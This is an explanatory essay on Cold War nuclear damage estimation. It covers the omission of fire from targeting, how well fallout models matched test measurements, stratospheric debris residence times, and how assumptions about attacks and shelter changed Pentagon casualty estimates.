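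Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent decades studying blast, came close to getting fire included. From the late 1970s, his team at Pacific-Sierra Research, a defence contractor, used government money to develop a method for predicting fire damage. Funding increased after 1983, when scientists began to worry that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter. By the early 1990s, Brode's group and government planners had predicted combined blast and fire damage for 50 sample targets and then 300, and had shown how to add fire to the existing system for predicting blast damage.

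The government nearly adopted the method early in 1991 but had shelved the project by the end of the year. The Cold War was over, and Brode's group had failed to convince senior officers that the change was feasible or necessary. "Fire is gravy," said Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the joint planning staff, who saw no particular need to measure it. As of October 2004, American planners still did not count fire when they predicted damage to their targets.

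### Two to five times what?

Eden's best-known figure is that under most circumstances fire damage would extend "two to five times farther than blast damage". Some reviewers repeated it as a multiple of lethality, but her article and the passage from her book quoted in Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* both refer to distance. A fire that reaches two to five times as far covers 4 to 25 times the area. Deaths would rise by a much smaller factor, because population usually thins out away from a city centre and many people close in would die even without the fire.

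The ratio also depends on the level of blast damage being compared. For a 1 Mt airburst, Postol estimated that 5 psi, enough to destroy a typical house, would extend to 6.5 km and the fire to 12 km, which is 1.8 times as far and covers 3.4 times the area. But 20 psi, which a planner might want for a much stronger building, reaches only about 2.8 km, so the fire extends more than four times as far. Eden's range is therefore plausible for sturdy targets in or near cities but too high for ordinary houses. It is also unsuitable for scaling death tolls, for which the range of 1.5 to 4.1 from Daugherty and colleagues is a better guide, though it applies only to 1 Mt airbursts.

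Burst height also affects the comparison, because a lower burst shortens the reach of moderate blast and makes fire look more important. Eden's book opens with a 300 kt weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon and burning 40 to 65 square miles. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at King's College London, criticised this example in *Physics Today*. His original review, *Whole World on Fire* (Zimmerman, 2005), gave the wrong yields and burst heights, for which he later apologised. *Book Review on Fire* (Zimmerman, 2005) gives his corrected objection, that an explosion comparable to Hiroshima's would have to be at about 5,000 feet.

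In the same exchange, Brode's *Book Review on Fire* (2005) defended the lower height as reasonable for that target, because it would put about 140 psi on a building with vital offices underground. Both points seem right. A planner might well choose 1,500 feet to destroy the Pentagon, but the example then exaggerates how much farther fire reaches than blast in an attack on a city.

Zimmerman and Brode disagreed less about the physics than the tone of the exchange suggests. Zimmerman agreed that very large weapons are mainly incendiary, but argued that for yields around 20 kt, blast does damage at greater distances than mass fire. Brode thought this rule of thumb too simple, partly because blast also starts fires. He also reported that the fire damage recorded at Hiroshima and Nagasaki agrees with modern predictions, which is a useful check for weapons of 15 to 21 kt but not for a fire with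 a radius of 12 km.

### Caution or error?

Zimmerman read Eden's book as alleging a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire. Eden (2005) replied in *Book Review on Fire* that she had argued against that explanation. Brode and Lewis, who had both worked inside the system, doubted or denied that a conspiracy had existed. One episode looks more suspicious. According to Burr, an Atomic Energy Commission official wrote in 1957 that the Pentagon had suppressed a study and destroyed every copy. The study had concluded that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted the full effects of an explosion. But the official's letter mentioned fallout rather than fire, so it is weak evidence of a plot to conceal firestorms.

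It is harder to tell whether planners could have included fire much earlier. Zimmerman argued that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Brode told Eden that it could have been done in 1948, 1954 or 1958. Brode admitted that he was not a disinterested bystander, and a method from 1948 would surely have been crude. But the 1980s method appeared after the government paid for it, which suggests that the lack of an earlier one was partly a choice.

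Leaving an unreliable effect out of targeting calculations can be sensible. A planner who counted on fire to meet the war plan's 95 percent standard might find a factory still standing after an attack on a foggy day, and fire would not destroy missile silos in any weather.

But planners could have counted some fire damage and still been cautious. Brode and Small estimated only a 1 in 40 chance that a 50 kt airburst would leave half the buildings unburned at 2 miles. By the cube-root law, the same weapon produces 5 psi out to only about 1.5 miles, so even a low estimate of the fire radius would have added to the predicted damage to ordinary buildings. Planners in 1961 did not have these figures, so their caution is easier to defend than Colley's decision thirty years later.

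Leaving out fire was probably cautious for some uses of the numbers and a mistake for others. If a planner ignores fire and one breaks out, the target is destroyed more thoroughly than necessary. But a president who ignores it may threaten or order an attack in the belief that it would kill half as many people as it really would. A death toll alone doesn't show which use it was meant for. Even in military planning, leaving out fire wasn't always cautious. As Gates and Kistiakowsky saw, underestimating each weapon's effects led planners to ask for more weapons, which would have killed more people.

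In her Forum on Physics and Society article, Eden describes how the United States wanted to warn India and Pakistan in May 2002 what a nuclear war would do to them. American intelligence analysts estimated 12 million deaths from blast effects and left out mass fires. Eden argues that including fire would undoubtedly have made the figure much higher. She may be too confident, because both countries' weapons were probably much closer in size to the Hiroshima bomb than to 1 Mt, and if the analysts used the Hiroshima death rates, their total already included many deaths from fire.

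## How well did fallout predictions match measured fallout?

Fallout caused most of the American deaths in the 1958 war game, and modellers could check it against weapons tests more directly than any other part of the calculation. Monitoring teams had measured where radioactive debris landed after dozens of explosions, so modellers could enter the yield, burst height and recorded winds, and compare the predicted map with the measured one. The most detailed model usually came within a factor of two of the measured area, but it was less reliable about direction. Forecasts made before an explosion, when nobody yet knew the winds, sometimes failed completely.

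### From the cloud to the ground

A nuclear explosion makes only about 55 grams of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, per kiloton of fission yield, according to Rowland (1994), in *Fallout Computer Codes*, a Pentagon-sponsored review. In a groundburst, they condense in and on the soil that the fireball draws up, so a model of local fallout has to keep track of that soil:

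1. **Cloud.** Calculate from the yield and the state of the atmosphere how high and wide the cloud grows.
2. **Particles.** Estimate how much soil it holds, in what sizes of grain, and how much radioactivity each size carries.
3. **Wind.** Let the grains fall, the largest first, and move them sideways with the wind at each height.
4. **Deposition.** Add up what lands at each point, and draw contours that join places with equal dose rates.
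5. **Decay.** Work out how the dose rate falls with time.

The model called DELFIC, which the US Defense Department used as its standard, shows how much guesswork these steps involve. Norment (1979), in *DELFIC*, gives this formula for the mass of soil in the cloud:

*m* = 0.0774 × *W*^(3/3.4) × (180 − *h*)² × (360 + *h*)

Here *m* is the mass in kilograms, *W* is the yield in kilotons and *h* is the burst height in feet divided by *W*^(1/3.4). By this formula, a 1 kt explosion at ground level lifts about 900 tonnes of soil, and a 1 Mt explosion lifts about 400,000 tonnes. Norment derived the constant 0.0774 from the fallout of a single test, Ess, in which the United States exploded a 1 kt device 67 feet underground in Nevada. The figure for a 1 Mt weapon is therefore extrapolated from a test with a thousandth of the yield.

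DELFIC's standard grain sizes also come from Nevada. Half the grains are smaller than 0.4 micrometres across, but half the mass is in grains larger than 130 micrometres, about the size of fine sand. The large grains make up most of the local fallout.

### How fast the radiation fades

Fission products are a mixture of hundreds of radioactive substances that decay at different rates. In 1948 the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner found that a simple formula describes the mixture fairly well:

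*R*(*t*) = *R*₁ × *t*^(−1.2)

*R*(*t*) is the dose rate *t* hours after the explosion, and *R*₁ is the rate at one hour. When the time since the explosion increases sevenfold, the dose rate falls to about a tenth.

Suppose that fallout has finished landing 10 hours after an explosion and the dose rate outdoors is 250 rem an hour (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). To get the total dose between two times, *a* and *b*, we add up the dose rate over the whole period:

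*D* = 5 × *R*₁ × (*a*^(−0.2) − *b*^(−0.2))

A rate of 250 rem an hour at 10 hours corresponds to an *R*₁ of about 3,960. Putting in 10 hours for *a* and 96 for *b* gives a dose of about 4,500 rem by the end of the fourth day, several times what would kill almost anyone. The rate would have fallen to about 17 rem an hour by then. Without decay, the dose would be 21,500 rem. Someone outdoors would receive nearly half of the 4,500 rem in the first 14 hours of exposure, so finding shelter quickly matters a great deal.

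The law is only an approximation. Substances with high boiling points condense early and tend to end up in the large grains that land near the explosion, while more volatile ones travel farther. The mixture and its rate of decay therefore change with distance. Ruotanen (1978), in *An Improvement to the WSEG Fallout Model Low Yield Prediction Capability*, reports that by 1965 analysts had recognised that using this law was one reason a widely used model predicted too much fallout.

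The measured maps also depend on the −1.2 power law, because monitors took readings at different times and analysts used the law to convert them to the dose rate one hour after detonation. An error in the law could therefore affect both the prediction and the measurement used to check it. Modellers also halve their calculated dose rates before comparing them with Nevada readings, because rough ground absorbs some radiation and survey meters miss some of it.

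### A fast model and a detailed one

The widely used model was WSEG-10, which the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group issued in 1959. It treats the cloud as a smooth, bell-shaped distribution of radioactivity and moves it with one average wind. An empirical function gives the rate at which radioactivity reaches the ground at each time after the explosion, and multiplying that time by the wind speed gives the distance at which it lands. WSEG-10 assumes that 80 percent of the radioactivity comes down locally. Analysts kept using it despite its known faults because its simplicity and speed mattered in studies of hundreds of explosions.

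WSEG-10 gained its speed by leaving out the stem of the mushroom cloud. This hardly matters for megaton-range explosions, because the cap holds almost all the radioactive material. But for yields of a few tens of kilotons or less, most of the fallout close to the explosion comes from the stem, according to *SIMFIC* (Norment, 1979). Ruotanen, an Air Force captain who had set out to program WSEG-10 on a pocket calculator, found that the model also made the clouds of small weapons too narrow. The predicted fallout patterns were too long and thin, with too much radioactivity near the explosion.

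The Defense Department began work on DELFIC in 1964 because its existing models often gave different results. DELFIC calculates the cloud's rise step by step, divides the cloud into parcels by height and grain size, and follows each parcel through winds that can vary with height, place and time. Norment, who maintained it, described the early version as a "voluminously documented hodgepodge" of contributions from several laboratories. It was also slow, and one simplified successor was meant to use 1 percent of its computing time. DELFIC was therefore used mainly for research and for judging other models, while large damage studies relied on cruder ones.

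### How large were the errors?

The fullest comparison of the two is in the Defense Nuclear Agency's *DNAF-1* (1981), a report that Norment also wrote. It compares the area inside each measured contour, and the distance to the contour's farthest point, with what each model predicted. These are the average errors, in percent:

| Test | Yield | Site | Area: DELFIC | Area: WSEG-10 | Distance: DELFIC | Distance: WSEG-10 |
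|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnie Boy | 0.5 kt | Nevada | 58 | 159 | 28 | 84 |
| Jangle-S | 1.2 kt | Nevada | 40 | 84 | 43 | 82 |
| Small Boy | low | Nevada | 63 | – | 44 | – |
| Koon | 150 kt | Bikini | 33 | 52 | 22 | 23 |
| Zuni | 3,380 kt | Bikini | 105 | 168 | 17 | 18 |
| All contours | | | 62 | 117 | 32 | 51 |

The overall averages cover different tests, because there was no comparable WSEG-10 prediction for Small Boy. On the four tests that both models covered, DELFIC was still more accurate, with average errors of about 61 percent for area and 28 percent for distance. Percentage errors make WSEG-10 look somewhat worse than it was, because overestimates can exceed 100 percent but underestimates cannot. A count of accurate predictions avoids this problem. Of the 14 contours in those four tests, DELFIC predicted the area to within a factor of two for 11, and WSEG-10 did so for 6.

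The largest errors were often in the most radioactive contours, close to the explosion. Without those contours, DELFIC's average area error falls from 62 to 42 percent and WSEG-10's from 117 to 90 percent. Norment defends DELFIC's weakness there by arguing that fallout adds very few casualties so near the crater.

WSEG-10 did worst on the smallest weapons. For the larger Koon and Zuni tests, it predicted distances almost as well as DELFIC. This is somewhat reassuring about estimates of national death tolls, because planners expected mostly large weapons. But WSEG-10 made Zuni's three outer contours about 70 percent too large, and errors that are usually in the same direction would not average out over hundreds of groundbursts in a war. Ruotanen thought WSEG-10 overestimated fallout casualties, whereas other estimates were too low because they left out mass fires.

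Errors in area and distance do not show whether a model predicted the fallout's direction correctly. DELFIC's distance error for Zuni was only 17 percent, but its predicted contours pointed between 35 and 53 degrees too far west. The far end of the outermost predicted contour was about 150 kilometres from its surveyed position. Such an error might not change a national total much, since fallout from another weapon could cover the area that the first one missed, but it would matter a great deal to a town deciding whether to evacuate.

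Norment also scored the overlap between the predicted and measured maps, weighted by radiation level, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. DELFIC's scores ranged from 0.11 for Zuni to 0.48 for Jangle-S. WSEG-10 scored slightly higher than DELFIC on Koon and Zuni. Norment thought the score was of little use because models that predict too large an area are more likely to cover the right places and so score better.

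Norment called DELFIC's accuracy good, particularly for the small explosions. That seems fair for a research model of a messy process. But the weapons in the 1958 scenario had an average yield of about 4 Mt, and Zuni was the only test in the table close to that size. Zuni's measured map was also one of the least reliable, because much of the fallout had landed in the sea, the survey ships used a method known to be inaccurate, and the map left out the most contaminated area around the atoll. The cloud also contained coral and seawater, for which Norment had no suitable grain sizes.

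### Which tests were independent?

A model's match with a test is weak evidence of its accuracy if its designers adjusted it to fit that test. Norment stressed that nobody had adjusted DELFIC to match any measured fallout pattern. That claim is mostly persuasive, since the soil constant came from Ess, which is not one of the five tests in the table. But the grain sizes came from Nevada fallout, which may have given DELFIC an advantage on the three Nevada tests. Other constants came from films and measurements of earlier nuclear clouds.

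WSEG-10's designers fitted the height, thickness and width of its cloud, and the rate at which fallout landed, to four early tests. Johnie Boy took place in 1962, three years after WSEG-10 appeared, so it was certainly an independent check, and WSEG-10 did badly on it. The older tests in the table may not be independent checks. At low yields, Ruotanen's improved version was much closer to DELFIC's predictions, but Ruotanen used no test data directly, so the result shows only that the two models agreed.

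Other models had weaker support. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory checked a model called KDFOC against nine tests (Schiff, 1973, *Problems with Predicting Fallout Radiation Hazard in Tactical Battlefield Situations*). The modellers didn't know the grain sizes, so they tried different values until the predicted pattern matched the measured one. The model could therefore reproduce those nine tests, but this doesn't show that it could predict the fallout from others. PROFET, a simplified version of DELFIC, reproduced dose rates above 20 roentgens an hour to within a factor of two on nine tests. (For gamma rays, a roentgen is roughly equal to a rem.) Its designers warned that it would be as accurate elsewhere only if the data on the weapon and winds were as good.

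The sources of a model's numbers are often hard to find. Rowland tried to trace the assumptions in the main fallout models back to measurements but had to give up because the published documents didn't contain the information. Different models gave different results from identical inputs, which often surprised users. Some of the differences reflected scientific disagreement, and others came from how the programs handled data. Even copies of the same model could differ, because users changed them without recording the changes.

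### Later tests of the models

Researchers have since repeated the comparisons with better computers and reconstructed weather. In Miller (2011), in *A Comparison in the Accuracy of Mapping Nuclear Fallout Patterns*, an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, the score depends on how much of the contaminated area a model missed and how much clean ground it wrongly marked as contaminated:

score = (missed + false) / (2 × overlap + missed + false)

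A score of 0 means that the two areas are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap. Miller compared several programs on six Nevada tests, including a version of DELFIC and HPAC, the main program that the US military then used for fallout:

| Test | Yield | DELFIC | HPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ess | 1 kt | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| George | 15 kt | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Zucchini | 28 kt | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Priscilla | 37 kt | 0.28 | 0.95 |
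| Smoky | 44 kt | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Johnie Boy | 0.5 kt | 0.33 | 0.98 |

For the Johnie Boy test, DELFIC's prediction covered 59 percent of the contaminated area, and 76 percent of the area it predicted was contaminated. HPAC's prediction covered 1 percent of the contaminated area. HPAC underestimated the affected area in all six tests, although planners believed it gave them the worst case. Miller blamed the underestimates partly on HPAC's inability to use winds measured at the site of the explosion.

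These scores overstate the models' accuracy, because Miller tried several settings for each test and reported the one that best matched the measured map. A newer program from the same institute did about as well as DELFIC overall, but its designer had built it for these six tests. All contaminated ground also counts equally in the scores, whatever the dose rate. For Priscilla, DELFIC scored 0.28 overall, but its inner contours, where the radiation was strongest, hardly overlapped the measured ones.

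The best evidence on what went wrong comes from Miller's two DELFIC runs on Johnie Boy, which differed only in their wind data. With only reconstructed winds, available at points about 210 kilometres apart, the score was 1.00, a complete miss. With winds measured at the site, it was 0.33.

DELFIC's rule for burst height was also questionable, because monitors measured local fallout after Zucchini, Priscilla and Smoky, which by that rule had exploded too high to produce any. Four of the six tests were poor stand-ins for a groundburst attack, since the devices exploded between 300 and 700 feet up. In *Mapping Nuclear Fallout Using the Weather Research & Forecasting (WRF) Model*, Schofield (2012) modelled three of these four tests with a program in which the fallout and the weather could affect each other, and judged that this gave more realistic fallout patterns.

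### When forecasters got it wrong

All these comparisons were made after the event, using measured or reconstructed winds. A forecaster also has to predict the winds. When the United States exploded a device called Turk in Nevada in March 1955, the fallout went in almost the opposite direction from the forecast. Schiff's report also shows large forecast errors for tests in 1957 and 1968. Schiff picked some of the more extreme cases, so they don't show how often forecasts failed. But test managers waited for settled weather before giving permission to fire, and nobody could count on that in a war.

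The US Army dealt with the problem by using danger zones in its manual that were larger than the area fallout would actually cover. The manual warned that nobody could reliably predict where within these zones the fallout would land. Commanders were normally supposed to move their troops based on radiation measurements, not the forecast. Schiff likewise thought the search for a perfect model would be fruitless, and recommended that the Army work with upper and lower limits.

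The worst failure had already happened, on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 5 Mt but got 15 Mt. They had treated lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, as almost inert, but fast neutrons split it and produced more material for fusion.

The task force had also expected the winds to carry the debris clear of inhabited islands. Instead it drifted east, and a gritty white ash fell on Rongelap, about 100 miles away. The 64 people there received roughly 175 rem before the Navy evacuated them two days later, and many developed burns and lost hair. Fallout also reached 18 Rongelap people on a neighbouring atoll, 28 American servicemen on Rongerik and more than 150 people on Utirik. It covered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, and sickened its 23 crew members. The radio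 operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

The high yield made the disaster worse but was not its only cause. A 5 Mt explosion in the same winds would probably have contaminated Rongelap too, though less severely.

Predictions for Bravo are hard to judge because most of the fallout landed in the sea, so there is no measured map, only a reconstruction by the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory. According to the Defense Nuclear Agency report, the laboratory put the area with more than 1,000 roentgens an hour, adjusted to one hour after the explosion, at about 23,700 square kilometres. With reconstructed winds, DELFIC predicted 1,800 and WSEG-10 predicted 2,600. For the area above 100 roentgens an hour, the laboratory's figure was 76,000 square kilometres, while DELFIC predicted 28,000 and WSEG-10 predicted 42,000. The models may have failed badly for very large weapons, or the reconstruction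 may have been wrong, but it is difficult to tell without measurements at sea.

### How long did debris stay in the stratosphere?

Large explosions also sent fine debris into the stratosphere. In the 1950s the main worry about this worldwide fallout was strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years. The body treats it like calcium, so it passes from grass to milk to children's bones. To forecast how much people would absorb, scientists needed to know when and where the debris would come down.

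Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, held that fallout reaching the stratosphere stayed there for five to ten years and spread evenly around the world before descending. This was reassuring because it meant no region would get much more than its share and some of the radioactive strontium would decay before it landed.

Suppose the same fraction of the remaining debris comes down each year. The share of strontium-90 that reaches the ground before it decays is then:

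share = 1 / (1 + 0.024 × *T*)

*T* is the average time in the stratosphere, in years, and 0.024 is the fraction of strontium-90 that decays in a year. The share that reaches the ground is 81 percent if *T* is ten years and 95 percent if it is two. Libby's long residence time therefore reduced the total by less than a fifth, which mattered much less than when and where the fallout landed.

Lester Machta, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, disagreed with Libby about where the debris would land. Studies of ozone and water vapour suggested that air rises into the stratosphere in the tropics and sinks back at higher latitudes, mostly in late winter and spring. If debris moved with the air, more of it would land in the temperate zones, which include most of the United States and Europe. E. A. Martell, a scientist at the Air Force's Cambridge research centre, argued that the debris also came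 down much faster than Libby thought, especially after Soviet tests in the Arctic.

Samples of soil and rain did show the most strontium-90 in the northern temperate zone. This was inconclusive, because Libby could attribute the excess to debris from smaller explosions that had never reached the stratosphere. Such debris comes down within weeks, at roughly the latitude of the test, and both Nevada and the main Soviet test sites are in the north.

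From 1957, American U-2 aircraft collected debris from the stratosphere at heights of up to about 70,000 feet, and balloons sampled higher altitudes. The samples showed that the debris was far from evenly mixed. In 1958, some American devices tested in the Pacific produced tungsten-185, a radioactive substance that other tests had not released in significant amounts. This let scientists identify debris from those explosions and follow it from the tropics towards the poles and down to the ground.

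Measurements of rain provided a separate check on the timing. The Soviet Union held a large series of Arctic tests in the autumn of 1958, after which the nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years. In the spring of 1959, fallout rose sharply in the north. The rain contained a lot of strontium-89, which has a half-life of only about 50 days, so a large share of the debris must have been months old rather than years old. With no new tests to replenish it, fallout then dropped quickly.

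In March 1959 members of Congress made public a Defense Department estimate that half of the debris left the stratosphere in about two years. Libby soon accepted that debris from the Arctic tests came down in less than a year. The time that debris, like soot, stays in the stratosphere depends on the latitude, height and season at which it enters, so no single figure was right for every explosion.

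The new findings raised near-term forecasts of strontium-90 fallout in the northern temperate zone, because more of it would land there and sooner. They also meant that less remained in the stratosphere to come down later. About three-quarters of the strontium-90 from atmospheric tests eventually landed in the Northern Hemisphere, and the most affected latitudes received two to three times the world average per square kilometre. Libby's assumption of even spreading would have made estimates for much of the United States and Europe too low by about that factor.

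The much larger tests of 1961 and 1962 provided another check on the timing. Strontium-90 fallout in the Northern Hemisphere peaked in 1963 and then fell by roughly half each year for several years. If the debris had stayed up for an average of ten years, fallout would have dropped by only about 10 percent a year.

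## How far did assumptions about targets, shelter and radiation move the totals?

In March 1974, US Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a limited nuclear attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. By July 1975, his department's estimates for such attacks had reached 18 million deaths and more. The estimates rose because Pentagon analysts had redone the calculation assuming a different attack, different winds and less shelter.

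### From 25,000 casualties to 18 million deaths

Schlesinger wanted the president to be able to threaten attacks smaller than all-out retaliation. These included counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's nuclear forces and their command rather than cities as such. The idea was easier to defend if such attacks killed few civilians. According to Daugherty and colleagues, Schlesinger never explained where his first figures came from. At the same hearing he also spoke of hundreds of thousands of casualties, and Senator Clifford Case asked how the Pentagon had arrived at its numbers.

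In September Schlesinger returned with computer calculations. An attack on American missile silos would kill about a million people, he said, and an attack on bomber bases about 500,000, compared with 95 to 100 million in an all-out attack. One version of the silo attack, with a 1 Mt warhead exploding above each of the 1,054 silos, would have killed about 800,000 people in total.

The senators were still sceptical and asked OTA to review the calculations. OTA set up a panel that included Sidney Drell and was chaired by Jerome Wiesner, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In February 1975 the panel reported that the imagined attacks were "evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of American missiles and bombers. It also doubted that people in cities would know where their shelters were, or would find 30 days of supplies there. The panel asked the Pentagon to vary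 these assumptions and estimate how much military damage each attack would do.

The Pentagon replied on 11 July 1975. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the record of a later congressional hearing, lists the results:

| Targets | Warheads on each silo | Assumed shelter | Destroyed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | Two 550 kt airbursts | – | – | under 4 million |
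| Silos | 550 kt airburst and groundburst | – | 42% of silos | 5.6 million |
| Silos | 3 Mt airburst and groundburst | – | 80% of silos | 18.3 million |
| Silos | Two 3 Mt groundbursts | – | – | about 20 million |
| Silos, bomber and submarine bases | Airburst and groundburst | good | 60% of military targets | 3.2 million |
| Silos, bomber and submarine bases | Two airbursts | poor | 60% of military targets | 6.7 million |
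| Silos, bomber and submarine bases | Two groundbursts | very poor | 57–60% of military targets | 16.3 million |

With an airburst and a groundburst on each silo, the table lists 5.6 million deaths from an attack on the silos alone, but only 3.2 million from an attack that also hits bomber and submarine bases. Analysts most likely assumed much better shelter for the larger attack.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Analyses of effects of limited nuclear warfare* made the exchange public in 1975. The committee later told OTA that the review had led to "substantially improved analyses" at the Pentagon. That description is fair, although the analyses improved mostly by showing how much the answer depended on the inputs.

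### Burst height, yield and wind

The best height for a 1 Mt airburst against a missile silo is about 1,000 feet (300 metres). That is well below the 870 metres needed to avoid much local fallout, so even the airbursts in these attacks produced some. "Limited Nuclear War", a 1976 Scientific American article by Drell and Frank von Hippel (who also worked on the 1986 Princeton study), reviewed the Pentagon's results and reported that groundbursts on the silos could cause four times as many fallout deaths as airbursts. The Pentagon considered both about equally good at destroying silos, but an attacker might still choose groundbursts because they don't need such precise placement.

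The month assumed for the attack mattered nearly as much. In one Pentagon calculation, casualties were three times as high with typical March winds as with typical June winds, because the fallout landed in different places. Wind speed also mattered in Drell and von Hippel's example of two 1 Mt groundbursts on each of the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. With an average wind of 20 miles an hour, fallout would be lethal to people indoors as far as the Illinois-Indiana border. At 60 miles an hour, it would be lethal as far as Virginia.

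These factors are large enough to explain most of the first big revision. Estimated deaths rose sevenfold, from 800,000 to 5.6 million, even though the yield aimed at each silo hardly changed when two 550 kt warheads replaced one of 1 Mt. If groundbursts are four times as deadly as airbursts, turning half of the attack into groundbursts multiplies deaths by about 2.5, which leaves a factor of 2.8 to explain. The analysts had also replaced August winds with March winds, the worst they found, and reduced the protection from shelter by a quarter. The effects don't multiply exactly, but together they are about the right size to explain the increase.

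The next increase, from 5.6 to 18.3 million deaths, came from larger warheads. The yield rose about five and a half times and deaths a little more than three times. *The Short-term Consequences of Nuclear War for Civilians* (Duffield and von Hippel, 1984) noted that 3 Mt was well above the usual estimates of 0.5 to 1 Mt for each warhead on Soviet multiple-warhead missiles. It suggested that the Soviet Union could get a similar result with 1 Mt on each silo and 20 Mt on the control centre for every ten silos. This averages 3 Mt per silo, half the yield in the Pentagon's case, but all of it would explode at ground level.

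Duffield and von Hippel had to reconstruct the Pentagon's assumptions for the bomber bases, because Schlesinger had given a figure of 300,000 deaths from a 1 Mt airburst over each of 46 bases, but not the burst height. Using the overpressure model and census data, they found that 300,000 deaths implied a height of about 5 kilometres. An attacker trying to wreck aircraft over the widest area would choose about 3 kilometres, which would more than triple the deaths, to about a million. As with the silos, the Pentagon's analysts had assumed an attack that would kill fewer civilians but also do less military damage.

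The choice of casualty model added further uncertainty. Duffield and von Hippel compared an overpressure model with a second curve, which they fitted to the Hiroshima deaths by assuming that heat had caused all of them. The two agree for Hiroshima, but for 1 Mt bursts 5 kilometres above the bases, the overpressure model gives 300,000 deaths and the heat curve 1.85 million. When they replaced each 1 Mt warhead with seven smaller ones exploding at about 2 kilometres, the heat curve gave the lower figure, 400,000 deaths compared with 1.6 million.

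The worst month depended on the target. Duffield and von Hippel estimated that a 1 Mt groundburst on each of ten naval bases would cause between 0.5 and 2.1 million deaths, depending on the month's winds. March winds, which caused the most deaths from the attack on the silos, gave the lowest figure for the bases, and August winds gave the highest. Using one month's winds for the whole country will therefore overstate deaths from some parts of the attack and understate deaths from others.

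### Would anyone launch such an attack?

The panel had asked about military damage because a low death toll means little if no enemy would choose the attack that produces it. Drell told the senators in September 1975 that the attack projected to kill 800,000 people would destroy well under half of the silos, even if every Soviet missile worked perfectly. He saw no military value in it. Even the one projected to kill 18.3 million would leave more than 200 land-based missiles, besides the bombers and the submarines at sea. The explosions of the first warheads to arrive could also destroy or deflect later ones.

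In the RAND report *How to Assess the Survivability of U.S. ICBMs*, Bennett (1980) calculated the range of possible results rather than a single one, and similarly concluded that the Soviet Union would face a very high risk in any attack on American silos, even with its more accurate missiles. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, was less reassured. He told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that he could well imagine Soviet leaders attacking military targets first, and sparing cities, if they thought war was unavoidable.

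Drell and von Hippel concluded that attacks with few casualties would be militarily insignificant, and that effective ones would kill very large numbers of people. The Pentagon's table supports this for attacks on silos, but less clearly for the comprehensive attacks. Two of those would destroy about 60 percent of their targets, but one would kill 3.2 million people and the other 16.3 million. The deadlier attack used more groundbursts, and analysts also assumed much worse shelter for it. So military effectiveness alone doesn't determine the death toll. Even the lower toll, though, is more than a hundred times Schlesinger's first figure.

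### How much would shelter help?

A shelter's protection factor is the radiation dose outdoors divided by the dose inside. An ordinary house has a factor of about 3. Estimates for a basement range from 10 to 40, and two feet of earth gives 50 to 100, the standard for official American shelters.

In the earlier example, the dose outdoors reached 4,500 rem by the end of the fourth day. Someone in a house with a protection factor of 3 would receive 1,500 rem, someone in a shelter with a factor of 10 would receive 450, and someone in an official shelter with a factor of 50 would receive 90. The Pentagon assumed that the LD50, the dose that kills half of the people exposed to it, was 450 rem received within a few days. On that assumption, practically everyone in the house and about half the people in the shelter would die, while almost everyone in the official shelter would survive.

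According to Drell, the 800,000 figure was based on the assumption that 35 percent of Americans would be in official shelters, 20 percent in basements and 45 percent in ordinary houses. Duffield and von Hippel describe a more optimistic assumption, in which everyone downwind found the best shelter available. In both cases, people had to stay sheltered for weeks. Halving the protection factors raised deaths by more than 50 percent.

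A strong shelter loses much of its value when people leave it. Daugherty and colleagues calculated that someone who spent two days behind a perfect shield and then went out for two hours a day would have an effective protection factor of only about 20. They therefore considered factors above 100 unrealistic, although some civil defence advocates used them.

In a 1976 exchange with Drell, the civil defence advocates Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner cited a National Security Council study in which a Soviet attack would kill 45 percent of Americans. Evacuating the cities beforehand would reduce this to 11 percent, and a $35 billion shelter programme to 5.5 percent. Drell agreed that civil defence could save many lives and that few people disputed the physics. The question was whether Americans would accept what civil defence required. A 1962 government plan, which was never carried out, called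 for a staff of 25 for every 100 people in a shelter, with 10 to 12 of them trained in advance.

Both sides could be right, because they were estimating different things. Broyles and Wigner described what a large civil defence programme could achieve, while the panel wanted to know what would happen to a population without one. The Pentagon's first estimate is hard to defend because it assumed close to the level of protection such a programme might provide, for a population that didn't have it.

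The executive-branch studies reviewed in OTA's 1979 report estimated 2 to 22 million deaths from an attack on all counterforce targets, and shelter assumptions also explain most of that range. The low figure is for everyone reaching a shelter with a protection factor of at least 25, and the high one is for everyone having a factor of 3. If people used existing shelters near their homes, the estimate was 14 million. For an attack on silos alone, the range was 2 to 20 million, mostly because the studies assumed different yields and burst heights.

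OTA thought totals below 8 to 10 million required quite optimistic assumptions. It considered the high end plausible only if no crisis preceded the attack, since a crisis would give the government time to teach people about fallout. OTA declined to choose a best estimate because the range of totals reflected uncertainty about the attack, the weather and people's behaviour.

Shelter made a large difference even in an all-out attack on military and economic targets. These are the estimates of American deaths, in millions, from three government agencies:

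| Agency | Share of groundbursts | No civil defence | Existing shelters | Cities evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | all | 155–165 | 110–145 | 40–55 |
| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency | half | 122 | 100 | 20 |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | about 40% | 105–131 | 76–85 | 69–91 |

The agencies disagreed most about evacuation. Evacuees would be far from the blast but would still need protection from fallout, and the agencies made very different assumptions about what protection would be available in the countryside. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also assumed a less extensive evacuation and a larger attack.

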